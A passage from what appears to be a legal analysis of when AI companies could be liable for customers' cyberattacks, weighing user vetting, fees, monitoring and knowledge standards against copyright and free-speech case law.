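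How well a gate addresses the danger helps to show whether it is a real precaution or a pretence. Requiring proof that a tester has permission to attack a network addresses the danger directly. Requiring a credit card only makes an attacker somewhat easier to trace. If employees had warned that the card check would stop nobody and the company still advertised it as protection, a plaintiff could argue that the company was reckless. Without such a warning, an ill-suited gate may show only poor judgement.

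Revenue is stronger evidence of intent when it rises with the harm. In *Cox*, the appeals court rejected a separate claim of vicarious liability, which requires a company to profit directly from wrongdoing it can supervise. The court found that Cox had not profited directly from its subscribers' infringement. A flat fee for a tool with many lawful uses is similarly weak evidence, whereas an AI company that took a share of each ransom would profit directly from the attacks.

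Monitoring can reverse the ranking. If the first company's staff see a vetted member preparing to attack the hospital but the staff leave the account open, that company is in a worse position than one that charged a fee and had no warning, because its staff knew who was involved and what was about to happen. The fee-only company can improve its position by watching for attacks and closing accounts quickly. If it never looks, a plaintiff can still argue that a careful company would have noticed.

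### Whether this would discourage precautions

A company that vets users and records risks creates evidence that a plaintiff can use. If courts treated that evidence as an admission of guilt, lawyers might advise companies to ask fewer questions and keep fewer logs. A provider might also withdraw a security tool from everyone, including defenders. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a similar problem with laws against threats. People who fear liability also avoid lawful speech that is close to the legal limit. Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind protects more of that speech, but it lets some threats go unpunished.

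But avoiding knowledge is a poor defence when the law requires only constructive knowledge, meaning that the company should have known. A company that sells an exploit-writing tool can't plausibly claim that an attack was unforeseeable. If it vets users, it loses a denial that few people would have believed, but gains evidence that it took care. The copyright cases support this, since enforcement helped Cox and the lack of filtering hurt Grokster.

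This reply is less convincing for monitoring, which can reveal a particular attack the company would otherwise never have discovered. Where liability requires actual knowledge, a company that doesn't monitor may face less legal risk than one that monitors but responds too slowly. A more lenient rule can also discourage precautions. Sotomayor objected that after *Cox*, internet providers could stop responding to piracy without fear of liability. Congress had offered legal protection to providers that cut off repeat infringers, and Cox's lawyer conceded that this protection would no longer have any effect.

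Courts can reduce both problems by treating a gate as evidence that the company foresaw a risk, and then judging the company by how it responded to warnings. The company would get credit for monitoring but would still have to act on what it found. The British and European laws go further for the services they cover, by requiring companies to assess the risk.
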